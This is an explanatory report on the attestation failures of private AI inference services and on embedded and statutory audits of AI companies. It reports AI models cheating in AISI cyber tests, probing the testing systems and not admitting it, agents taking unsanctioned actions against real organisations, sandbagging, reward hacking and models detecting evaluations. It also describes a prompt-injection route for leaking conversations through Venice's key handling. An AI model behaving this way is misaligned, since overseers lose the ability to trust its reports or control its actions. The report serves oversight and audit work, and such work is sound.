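Daniel Kang's research group audited six TEE-based systems for AI inference in *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*. Kang (2026) reports in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that the group found nine recurring classes of failure, including a model mismatch, unchecked generation settings, and missing evidence that the CPU and GPU took part in the same inference. Verification could pass despite any of them.

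An operator can serve the wrong model undetected when the hardware measures the serving software but not the weights. Suppose a customer orders a 70-billion-parameter model, and the attested program loads whatever weights file the operator supplies. If the operator supplies an 8-billion-parameter model, the program's hash stays the same, so the customer's software finds it on its approved list and accepts the server. To prevent this, the program has to hash the weights as it loads them and include that hash in its attestation evidence, and the customer's software has to check it against the hash of the model the customer ordered.

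Generation settings, such as the temperature and the maximum answer length, can cause the same problem even if the weights are right. An operator could save money by lowering the maximum length, and a check that covered only the program and the weights would still pass.

Meta's design tries to avoid the weakness of the missing link between the CPU and GPU by having the confidential virtual machine check the GPU itself.

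In all these examples, the customer can't be sure that the service performed the computation they approved. A service that does perform it can still mishandle the customer's data. Kang points out that an approved program could return the correct answer while logging the prompt on the host, outside the TEE.

The audit is evidence of what a dishonest provider could have done, but it doesn't show that any provider substituted a model or logged prompts. Six systems are also too few to estimate how common the failures are. Still, finding nine recurring classes of failure in so small a group suggests that developers easily overlook these checks.

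### Phala's server in developer mode

Phala runs models only in TEEs and uses attestation as evidence that it keeps its promise of zero data retention. According to Miller, Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter disconnected after the Dragos study. Attackers had reached a Phala server running in a developer bypass mode. Developers use such modes for testing because a fully sealed machine is hard to debug, but the modes aren't meant for customers' data.

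The attackers also had to get through systems that the TEE didn't protect. Miller, citing Phala's incident report, writes that they got in through the company's monitoring dashboard. Kang, citing the same report, writes that an attacker could read inference requests even though the TEE hardware worked as designed.

Miller argues that a properly used TEE should have stopped this attack. A strict client could also have helped by refusing to send prompts to a server in developer mode, provided the attestation showed that mode. But most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, and customers who use a router don't normally connect to the TEE directly. The attestation protects them only if the router checks it on their behalf.

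Several people had noticed the problem earlier. Miller's public scorecard, *Is private inference real yet?*, combines daily checks of providers' attestation evidence with judgments on matters that software can't check. By May 2026, it listed Phala as failing the requirement that a service have no backdoors or debugging paths. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had also reported that Phala's production traffic was passing through software left in a developer bypass mode.

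Juraj Bednar, who had written a program for encrypting prompts to the AI service Venice, gave another warning in August. Venice sends some of its encrypted traffic through a gateway that Phala operates. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar (2026) found that this gateway used a development version of dstack, an open-source framework for running applications in TEEs. The gateway also built its code each time it started, partly from files saved earlier, instead of running a fixed program whose exact hash the hardware had measured. An outsider could therefore confirm how the gateway was supposed to build its code, but not exactly what it was running. This gateway may not have been the server the attackers reached in November.

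Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an attack earlier that year on the company's management software. On June 1, somebody used a bug in Phala's cloud API to change other customers' confidential virtual machines. Phala said it fixed the bug, reversed every unauthorised change, banned the accounts involved and emailed the affected customers. Somebody has to be able to install and update the software inside a TEE, and an attacker who gains that power doesn't need to break the isolation. Clients that check the measurement would notice only if the attacker changed something the measurement covers.

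Phala lost all its OpenRouter traffic after the November breach. According to Miller, OpenRouter had sent it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day in the month up to November 11. Miller notes that TEE providers were overrepresented among the disconnected companies, since together they carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. The sample is only three companies, so this is weak evidence that TEE providers are less secure than others.

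### NEAR AI's flaw inside the TEE

On November 8, 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, to run their own code on one of NEAR AI's inference servers. The company's TEE was switched on and running the software NEAR AI had published, which included SGLang.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the attacker could have observed requests the server was processing that day, including those sent in confidential mode. It explains that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the environment. A program must read a prompt to answer it, so an attacker who controls the program can read the prompt too.

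Attestation would probably not have exposed the attack while it was happening, because code an attacker introduces after the software loads doesn't change the measurement. A customer checking the server on November 8 would presumably have received a valid report listing the approved, vulnerable version of SGLang.

The attacker also used the inference server to get into the rest of the company's systems. NEAR AI confirmed that the attacker downloaded names, email addresses and some billing details for about 100 users of Private Chat, a product it had already discontinued. The attacker also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that didn't run in the TEE. Logs exposed two customers' API keys. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had reached stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

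The thefts the company confirmed were from systems outside the TEE, but confidential prompts may have been exposed inside it. A TEE doesn't by itself stop a compromised program inside it from connecting to other machines, so operators have to restrict those connections separately.

NEAR AI replaced its credentials, took Private Chat offline, fixed SGLang on all its inference servers and reported the flaw to the SGLang project. It said it would now test the inference software and the services around the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself. It kept the code, dependencies and deployment settings public "so that anyone can verify what is running".

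NEAR AI contacted users whose account details or agents the attacker had accessed, and later said that anyone who hadn't heard from it didn't need to do anything. But The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reports that the company hadn't said whether it had contacted people whose requests went through the affected server. If it keeps no record of those requests, it may be unable to identify them. The browser maker Brave uses a NEAR AI TEE for some chats with its Leo assistant, and NEAR AI hadn't said whether the affected server handled any of those chats.

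#### What teemoon had noticed

According to Miller, the attacker reached the flaw through SGLang's administrative functions. These are supposed to require a password, but NEAR AI's configuration never set one. Only a proxy, a program that passes on permitted requests, kept outsiders away from them, and a bug in the proxy let one of the attacker's requests through.

The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had come close to finding this. It has published a review of every software image NEAR AI has used since July, dozens in all. Its reviewers flagged the missing password in August and noted in September that the proxy was the only barrier. In its account of the incident, teemoon acknowledged that its audits had missed both steps the attacker used. The reviewers didn't realise that one of the exposed functions could run code, and they didn't find the bug in the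 proxy.

A missing password probably looked like a minor problem while the proxy seemed secure. Reviewers have to judge which of many small weaknesses matter, and that is hard when an attack combines several of them.

Because NEAR AI's configuration was public, teemoon was able to describe the weakness about three months before the attack. Reviewers who had only a hash of the configuration couldn't have seen that it lacked a password. The attacker could have read the same files, though there is no evidence that they did.

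Miller's scorecard had rated NEAR AI one stage above Phala, partly because NEAR AI recorded every change to its configuration's hash on a public blockchain. The rating also assumed that customers used a client that refused a new version until somebody had reviewed and accepted it. These measures make it harder for an operator to secretly introduce different software, but they don't make approved software secure, so the attack could succeed despite the better rating.

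### Venice's substitutable key

Venice resells access to AI models and offers end-to-end encryption, so prompts pass through its servers unread on their way to a TEE. In November, a researcher known as KTibow reported a weakness in how answers are sent back to users.

To keep the answer private, the program in the TEE must encrypt it with the user's key. In the format Venice uses, that key is sent unencrypted alongside the encrypted prompt. Miller reports that Venice's server rewrites the unencrypted part of every request. Someone inside Venice, or an intruder on its servers, could therefore replace the user's key with their own, and the TEE would encrypt the answer so that they could read it.

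KTibow added that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction telling the model to repeat the conversation. The answer would then also reveal the user's earlier messages, which Venice couldn't decrypt directly.

This was a fault in the design, and KTibow's report doesn't show that anybody used it to read customers' conversations. But it undermines Venice's privacy claim, since the main purpose of end-to-end encryption is to remove the need to trust the intermediary.

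A perfect attestation check wouldn't have prevented the key substitution, because the TEE would have been running the approved program on genuine hardware. The program would have encrypted the answer with the key it received, as its developers intended. In principle, Venice could fix this by having the user's software put the key inside the encrypted request. The intermediary couldn't then attach a different key to the user's prompt, because it can't read the prompt.

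NEAR AI created the format Venice used, and Phala kept it as an older path alongside newer ones. A fault in a shared format can therefore affect several companies at once.

Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller and two by Bednar, had missed the flaw. The reviews weren't independent, because Miller says they all looked at the same code. Four independent reviews, each with a 50% chance of finding a flaw, would all miss it only about 6% of the time. Bednar's August account carefully follows the prompt from the user's computer through the gateway to the next machine, checking the attestation along the way. This made it easy to overlook the key for the answer, which wasn't part of the encrypted prompt.

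### Who reviews the software

Miller found only one professional audit of the software under these services, a 2025 audit of dstack by the security firm zkSecurity. NEAR AI and Phala build on dstack, and Venice's encrypted service uses it through them. Miller also knew of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covered this software, so researchers who look for flaws in it are generally unpaid.

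Miller describes the volunteers' basic method as collecting a service's attestation evidence and looking for anything the host could change without the change appearing in the evidence. This is a sensible way to look for an operator's backdoor, and the volunteers used it to find the development software in Phala's gateway. It is less suited to finding a fault in a message format or a programming error in software that everyone agrees is running, such as NEAR AI's proxy.

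Trail of Bits found 28 issues in WhatsApp's private AI service before launch. Meta fully fixed 16, partly fixed four and left eight minor ones unfixed. This is only one system, but Meta has far more money than Phala or NEAR AI, so it seems unlikely that their services had few issues left to find.

### A provider's list of its own gaps

Sol pbc, a small company that makes journal software, has described the limits of its attested service in unusual detail. Users can run its AI model on their own computers or pay to run it on confidential hardware in Microsoft's cloud. In *confidential processing*, jer and extro (2026) explain that the user's software checks the processor, the GPU and the connection before sending anything. The company also removed every means of logging in to the server.

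The server caches state from recent prompts to process repeated text faster. This state stays in the cache until newer data replaces it or the machine restarts. A second cache, for pictures, isn't separated by user. Neither cache writes to disk, but data stays in memory after the answer is sent. Whether that counts as retention depends on the exact wording of the provider's promise. The provider plans to clear the prompt cache whenever a connection closes, and to do the same with the picture cache or switch it off.

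In November, sol pbc introduced a new software image that fixed two security flaws in the old one. The approved hashes are built into the app, so users who haven't updated it can't verify the new image. The company therefore kept the flawed image running while people updated. Even a user with the latest app might connect to the old image, which would pass every check.

A provider could avoid this by shutting down the old servers immediately, but users with older apps would then lose the service. Apps could instead fetch new approved hashes automatically, but whoever supplies the hashes could then approve bad software. Sol pbc hopes eventually to have a public log outside its control, which would at least make such approvals visible.

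The company also said that nobody outside it had rebuilt the image or audited the design. It plans to arrange both after closing the gaps it knows about. According to jer and extro, none of the evidence shows what the software does afterwards, so the promise to keep nothing depends on how the company built the software.

### Proving that software handles data properly

One response to these failures is to prove mathematically that the software can't mishandle data. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof for a particular program.

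In December 2026, Kang presented Confine, a project that tries two approaches. The first, Verity, is an inference service designed for verification from the start. The second, Bastion, developed with Intrinsic Technologies, proves a narrower property of an existing program without changing it.

#### Verity

Verity runs Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Verity's proofs cover the correctness of the inference and the privacy of the data. A successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through the requesting client's encrypted channel. Verity also verifies how the service creates worker processes and reuses private memory.

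Reusing memory between requests can let one user's data affect another user's answer. While a language model generates an answer, it stores intermediate results in a key-value cache. Suppose Alice sends a medical record that fills 900 positions in the cache, and Bob then sends a message that fills 200. If a bug makes the program read position 201 while answering Bob, it will use data left over from Alice's record. An ordinary memory-safety check finds no error, because the program is allowed to read that memory, but Bob's answer now depends partly on Alice's data. Verity rules this out by proving that a response depends only on the current request.

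The same property would rule out some hidden interventions, such as a steering vector secretly added for certain customers, because the response would then depend on something other than the request and the approved model. It would not rule out steering that the provider included in the version it asked customers to approve, or a trigger in the model's own weights, because both would be part of what customers approved.

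#### Bastion

Bastion's proof is about llama2.c, a compact open-source program that runs Llama 2 models. It covers the compiled program, so it doesn't rely on the compiler having translated the source code correctly. The proof shows that the program can't create, change or delete files, and can write its output only to one private pipe, a channel that passes data to another program on the same machine.

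The proof holds for any weights in the supported Llama-2-7B layout. A provider could therefore retrain the model or keep its weights secret without a new proof.

The property is useful but limited. Bastion doesn't establish that an answer is correct, so a program that replied to every question with the same word could pass. The proof that llama2.c writes only to its pipe doesn't cover what the program at the other end does, so the service still retains data if that program keeps a log.

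#### What the proofs assume

According to Kang, formal verification covers all executions within its model. The model describes how the software and hardware are supposed to behave, so the proof may not apply to a real machine that behaves differently.

Customers also need attestation to connect the proof to the server, so an operator who used a hardware attack to forge an attestation report could claim to be running Verity while running something else.

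A proof of this kind, showing that NEAR AI's serving software could send data only to the right client, might have ruled out the November attack, because it would have had to cover the administrative functions too. A proof about the approved software would not have fixed Phala's problem that month, which came from running a server in the wrong mode.

Proving that the TEE always encrypts an answer with the key attached to the request would not have exposed the flaw in Venice's design. The developers would have needed to prove that the key belonged to the person who wrote the prompt. Verity's guarantee about the requesting client's channel is closer to this, but somebody still has to check that its definition of "requesting client" matches what users expect.

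#### The distance to a production service

Verity's model has less than a tenth of the parameters of the 8-billion-parameter model in the Attestable Audits prototype, and far fewer than commercial models. Llama2.c is also much simpler than software such as SGLang, which handles many customers' requests together and can spread one model over several GPUs. Commercial providers often change their serving code, and a change can invalidate a proof.

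Many services also pass a prompt between several machines. Bednar describes a gateway at Venice that decrypts the prompt, checks the next machine's attestation and forwards the text to it. A proof about the program on one machine does not cover the programs on the others. Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026) developed Cerisier, a logic for proving properties of systems that mix trusted, untrusted and attested code. It tracks how much one component can rely on another after a successful attestation. They write that no earlier formal verification technique could prove such properties for a whole system, so this work is still at an early stage.

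*Trust and Verify*, by Birgersson, Artho and Balliu, proposes attaching guarantees to a formal specification of what a function must do. The provider can then upgrade the code without users having to inspect it again, as long as the new version meets the same specification. This could ease sol pbc's difficulty with approved hashes, though the new version might still have flaws that the specification doesn't cover.

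Someone also has to check the proof against the program, which closed-source providers keep secret. Researchers have suggested putting a small public checker in the TEE. It would run the provider's program only if the program complied with a privacy policy. Customers would need to trust the checker and the hardware, but wouldn't need to see the program. This seems most practical for simple rules, such as where a program may write data. Whoever writes the policy would still have to think of every way a prompt could leak.

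## Third-party audits of AI companies

Somebody has to read a program's code to prove that it handles data properly, and a provider of closed software will usually show the code only to people it has chosen. Outside auditors can also examine things that hashes and test prompts don't cover, such as how the company trained a model, whether its monitoring covers every internal use of that model, and how staff respond to alarms. How much an audit proves depends mainly on what the company lets the auditors see.

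### What each kind of access can test

Until recently, most auditors of leading models had only black-box access, meaning they could send prompts and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors also need white-box access, meaning access to the weights and the numbers a model computes while it runs. The paper also recommended "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, training data and the company's own test results.

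*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the minimum auditors should accept, which is compatible with Casper's view that such access isn't enough. Queries give direct evidence about a particular system, and auditors can easily repeat them. The paper also treats the results as reflecting how the system behaves in practice, which is true only if the provider gives auditors the same service as its customers and the model doesn't act differently during tests.

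Ordinary queries would have been a poor way to find Claude Fable 5's original safeguard, which secretly weakened some answers about AI development. Queries work better for checking common behaviour, such as whether a chatbot refuses to help people make explosives.

A company can also give auditors a model without its safeguards, either by switching off the filters or by supplying a "helpful-only" version trained to answer every request. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that cybersecurity and biology testers tried models both with and without safeguards. Auditors can use an unprotected model to test claims about capability by finding out how much it would help someone who got past the filters. An auditor with both versions of Fable could also have asked each the same questions about AI development and compared the answers.

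Tests of an unprotected model don't measure the product customers use. OpenAI (2026) made this point in August, after two testing partners reported that models had gone beyond the boundaries of their tests. Such tests can also be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its agents open internet access and disables some of their safety filters. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

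Some auditors can read a model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task. OpenAI says this helped assessors identify cases of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. With access to the weights, auditors can also train the model to bring out hidden abilities, or look for internal patterns that accompany deception. Even then, they can't rule out a carefully planted trigger that sets off hidden behavior.

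Source code would probably have exposed Fable's safeguard fastest, because an auditor could have found the rule that activated it. Reading the code is also the main way to test a claim about data handling. Logs show what the system did, so an auditor could have used them to count how often the safeguard acted and compared the result with Anthropic's published estimate. Under zero data retention, an auditor can check that the logs contain no prompts, but can't use those logs to study the model's behaviour.

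Interviews help auditors work out which files and logs to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". Interviews matter most for measures that only a few people know about, although those people may have the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

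Auditors sometimes review a company's methods without testing the model themselves. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI showed assessors its methods and results over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. A review like this can expose a badly designed experiment, but the reviewers still rely on the company's report of what happened.

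### Levels of assurance

An "independent audit" may involve a week of sending prompts or a year inside the company. AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026, has proposed a scale to distinguish such audits. Its head, Miles Brundage, previously led policy research at OpenAI. AVERI's founding framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and 47 co-authors, sets out four AI Assurance Levels, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The lowest level is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The highest is continuous verification, designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

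The framework covers companies' practices as well as their models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, took a similar approach in a pilot early in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies instead of individual releases. Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

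Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why many evaluators want to start testing before the final checkpoint, the saved copy of a model about to be released. A company may use a model internally for a long time before releasing it, and some of the worst risks could arise during that period. Many risks also depend on the company's controls, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, cites an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It argues that testing the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

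Apollo's preferred remedy is embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work within the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies start hosting such assessments now. Under its proposal, the assessments would cover at least how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

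### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On November 16, the company published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to study scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine:

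- whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls
- whether tests can provoke it into doing so
- whether it has done so during internal use
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt

METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good results, and models sometimes find ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. METR can test checkpoints from the run and read records of the model's work and the alarms it set off. Within that access, METR chooses what to investigate, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for an assessment of its monitors, according to the company's description in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

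Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI runs only internally, and to many transcripts from earlier training and tests.

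Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will use it to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is weaker as an independent check on the company's claims.

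### The terms they work under

OpenAI sets the scope of each assessment. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It also states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, went further in his criticism, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale said this could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result. For instance, Apollo might find that one stage of training gave a model no reason to evade its monitors, but be unable to tell whether another stage did.

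The assessors work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI provides Transluce's team with computers, infrastructure and desks, and lets it bring some of its own tools and tests. Working on site makes it easier for OpenAI to share sensitive models without letting copies leave the building. It presumably also makes it easier for OpenAI to see which records the assessors open, so an assessor would have little chance of investigating possible concealment unnoticed.

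Conversations with staff are more restricted. Under Apollo's terms, its assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with an employee who contacts them and isn't on a pre-approved list. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

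Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless Apollo establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation, but it is unrelated to hardware attestation. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If the records were outside Apollo's scope and OpenAI declined to confirm, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish the engineer's claim. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but also gives it considerable control over unrecorded information that employees know.

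How much an outside assessor can learn from interviews depends on whether employees feel safe to talk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, shortly before the pilots, and in October they wrote to the company's oversight bodies. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that the dismissals and the way the company explained them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. The letter gives only the researchers' side of the dispute. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) took the affair as a sign that AI labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

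#### Money, conflicts and disputes

OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. In other kinds of auditing, a cooling-off period is the time an auditor must wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest and must approve each person, which also gives OpenAI some control over who examines it.

Transluce is not charging for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but an assessor may still hope to be invited back. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's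 independence, although few auditors examine a company that recently considered buying them.

If Transluce objects to a refusal or a redaction, it first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly if that process fails. The committee is independent of the company's management but is part of the OpenAI organisation, so the procedure has no outside arbitrator.

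#### What the company can keep out of the report

Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI receives it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because risks from internal use are one of the main reasons for embedding assessors. The public report could describe problems in a released model but omit worse ones in its unreleased successor. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete version.

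Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three subjects. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

These terms are better than OpenAI's earlier ones because readers of Apollo's reports should at least learn if OpenAI withheld evidence, and roughly how much that matters. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required its written approval before an assessor could publish anything. They also made the contract's terms and any output from unreleased models confidential. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve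 its post. Readers of such a post can't tell whether the company removed anything.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. This would make omissions easier to see. If a company claims that its monitors cover all internal use, but the evaluator can examine only half the systems, the evaluator can report the claim as unverified. An open-ended account of what the evaluators found interesting might never mention the other half.

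### How a sound audit can still mislead

Even a careful and honest audit can mislead customers, for example if the model changes afterwards. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, and OpenAI may have finished another by the time the findings appear. The prototypes described earlier could link a test result to the weights a customer is using, but they couldn't show that a finding about how quickly staff respond to alarms is still accurate, for example after a team loses half its members.

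The company may also choose what the auditor sees. Suppose it has 100,000 transcripts of a model's work, and the model evades a monitor in 200 of them. A random sample of 2,000 transcripts would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of the 200. If the company picks the 2,000 itself, the auditor can't calculate that chance. Even an honest company might supply a biased sample, for example if an engineer picks the transcripts that are easiest to export.

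The company could commit to its whole archive of transcripts by publishing a salted hash of it, and the auditor could then choose transcripts at random. The company couldn't remove an awkward transcript after the auditor had chosen it. But it could have left the transcript out before computing the hash, so the auditor would still need another record, such as the computing time used, to check that the archive was complete.

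An audit can also mislead if the company has seen the questions in advance. According to MINT Research, three Google DeepMind researchers write in a post about privately administered benchmarks that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most in cybersecurity tests and government-run tests. Hiding the prompts prevents the company from preparing the model for particular questions, but the model can still detect that it is being tested.

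### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

In its cyber tests, AISI hides a string of letters and numbers, called a flag, in a simulated computer system and asks a model to find it by hacking. Each task has rules about what the model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules forbid. A model might cheat by looking up the solution online or attacking the software that runs the test.

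AISI used another language model to review everything the tested models had written and done. Staff refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating they had found by hand. Because the monitor can miss cases, the resulting cheating rates are lower bounds.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested by the institute (AISI) attempted to cheat some of the time, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones, so AISI thinks a developer's training methods strongly influence how often a model cheats.

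In one case, AISI accidentally gave the model an impossible task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI acknowledges it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

AISI also tested two easier ways to detect cheating. Staff asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, but the models didn't reliably admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules. Reading the chain of thought wasn't sufficient because models often cheated without writing anything about it. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

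Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to their knowledge no successful cheat has inflated a published figure. Auditors may not have time to do this before a release. When METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, it reported that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

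### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test could also distort the results by behaving better than it would in real use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, a test with 500 scenarios would have about 20 in which the model didn't mention this possibility, and it might still have suspected a test in some of those.

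The figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved well because it suspected a test. A cautious model might also suspect a test during ordinary work, in which case its suspicion wouldn't help it tell tests from real use. To find out whether suspicion affected the model's behavior, an auditor would need to know how often it expresses such suspicions in real use, and whether it behaves differently when it doesn't express them.

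Auditors can't answer those questions by running more artificial scenarios. Records of real work might answer them, but auditors can get those records only with the company's help. This is a strong argument for embedded assessments like Apollo's, which covers, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their controls during internal use. Access to the weights may also help, because researchers can try to suppress the internal patterns that accompany suspicion and then repeat the test.

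### Audits required by law

OpenAI volunteered for its pilots, so it could set most of the terms. Large AI developers will have less choice under Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, and a company can't cancel one because it disliked the previous one. But yearly audits are much less frequent than the continuous assessment GovAI recommends, and a company might release several models between them.

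Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to a model through its API or by other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses the Commission could be fined, whereas OpenAI would face at most criticism in a report for refusing a request from Transluce.

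The Commission has the power to evaluate models, but it doesn't necessarily examine every release. Its evaluations also have the same technical limits as anyone else's, since a model can detect a regulator's test just as easily.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Providers often answer customers' questions about trust with a SOC 2 report. This is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, its procedures for matters such as security and confidentiality, though people commonly call it a certification. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often several months to a year.

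Suppose a company states that only 12 approved employees can read stored prompts. A SOC 2 auditor might compare the list of approved people with the accounts that have access, then pick 25 past access requests and check whether a manager approved each one. These checks provide useful evidence for the company's claim. They are much weaker evidence that the company deletes every prompt, unless the auditor also tested deletion on every system that receives a copy.

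A SOC 2 auditor can check whether a company followed its procedure for approving changes, but doesn't ask the model political questions to look for bias or search its weights for a hidden trigger. If Anthropic's engineers had followed the company's approval procedure when they added Fable's hidden safeguard, the change could have passed a SOC 2 audit.

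## Private customer review compared with public audit

A customer who wants more than a SOC 2 report can ask for a private review, in which its own experts, or people it hires, inspect code or evidence under a confidentiality agreement. In a public audit, anyone can read the material or at least the findings. A private review requires the provider's consent, whereas researchers can examine published material, such as Apple's server images, without asking anyone.

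| | Private customer review | Public audit |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | Whatever the provider agrees to show, which can include source code and secret filters | Whatever the provider has published, or an auditor's findings |
| Skill and time | Specialists for weeks or months, if the customer can pay | Anything from a few volunteers to a large research community |
| Motive to look | The customer's own data is at risk | Reputation, curiosity, rewards for finding flaws, or competition |
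| Freedom to speak | Set by contract | Complete for published code, and set by contract for a hired auditor |
| Later versions | Covered if the contract and budget allow | Open to anyone if the provider keeps publishing, but nobody has to look |
| Who benefits | Mainly that customer | Everyone, including attackers |

The best argument for private review is that it keeps filters secret. A bank's experts could inspect a misuse classifier and check that it doesn't worsen the answers the bank gets, without helping attackers evade it.

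Large customers also have strong reasons to inspect a provider's code, and some power to insist on it. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change in its data retention policy. A small business has less influence. When OpenAI announced its monitoring system in August, it didn't offer customers of any size a look at the code.

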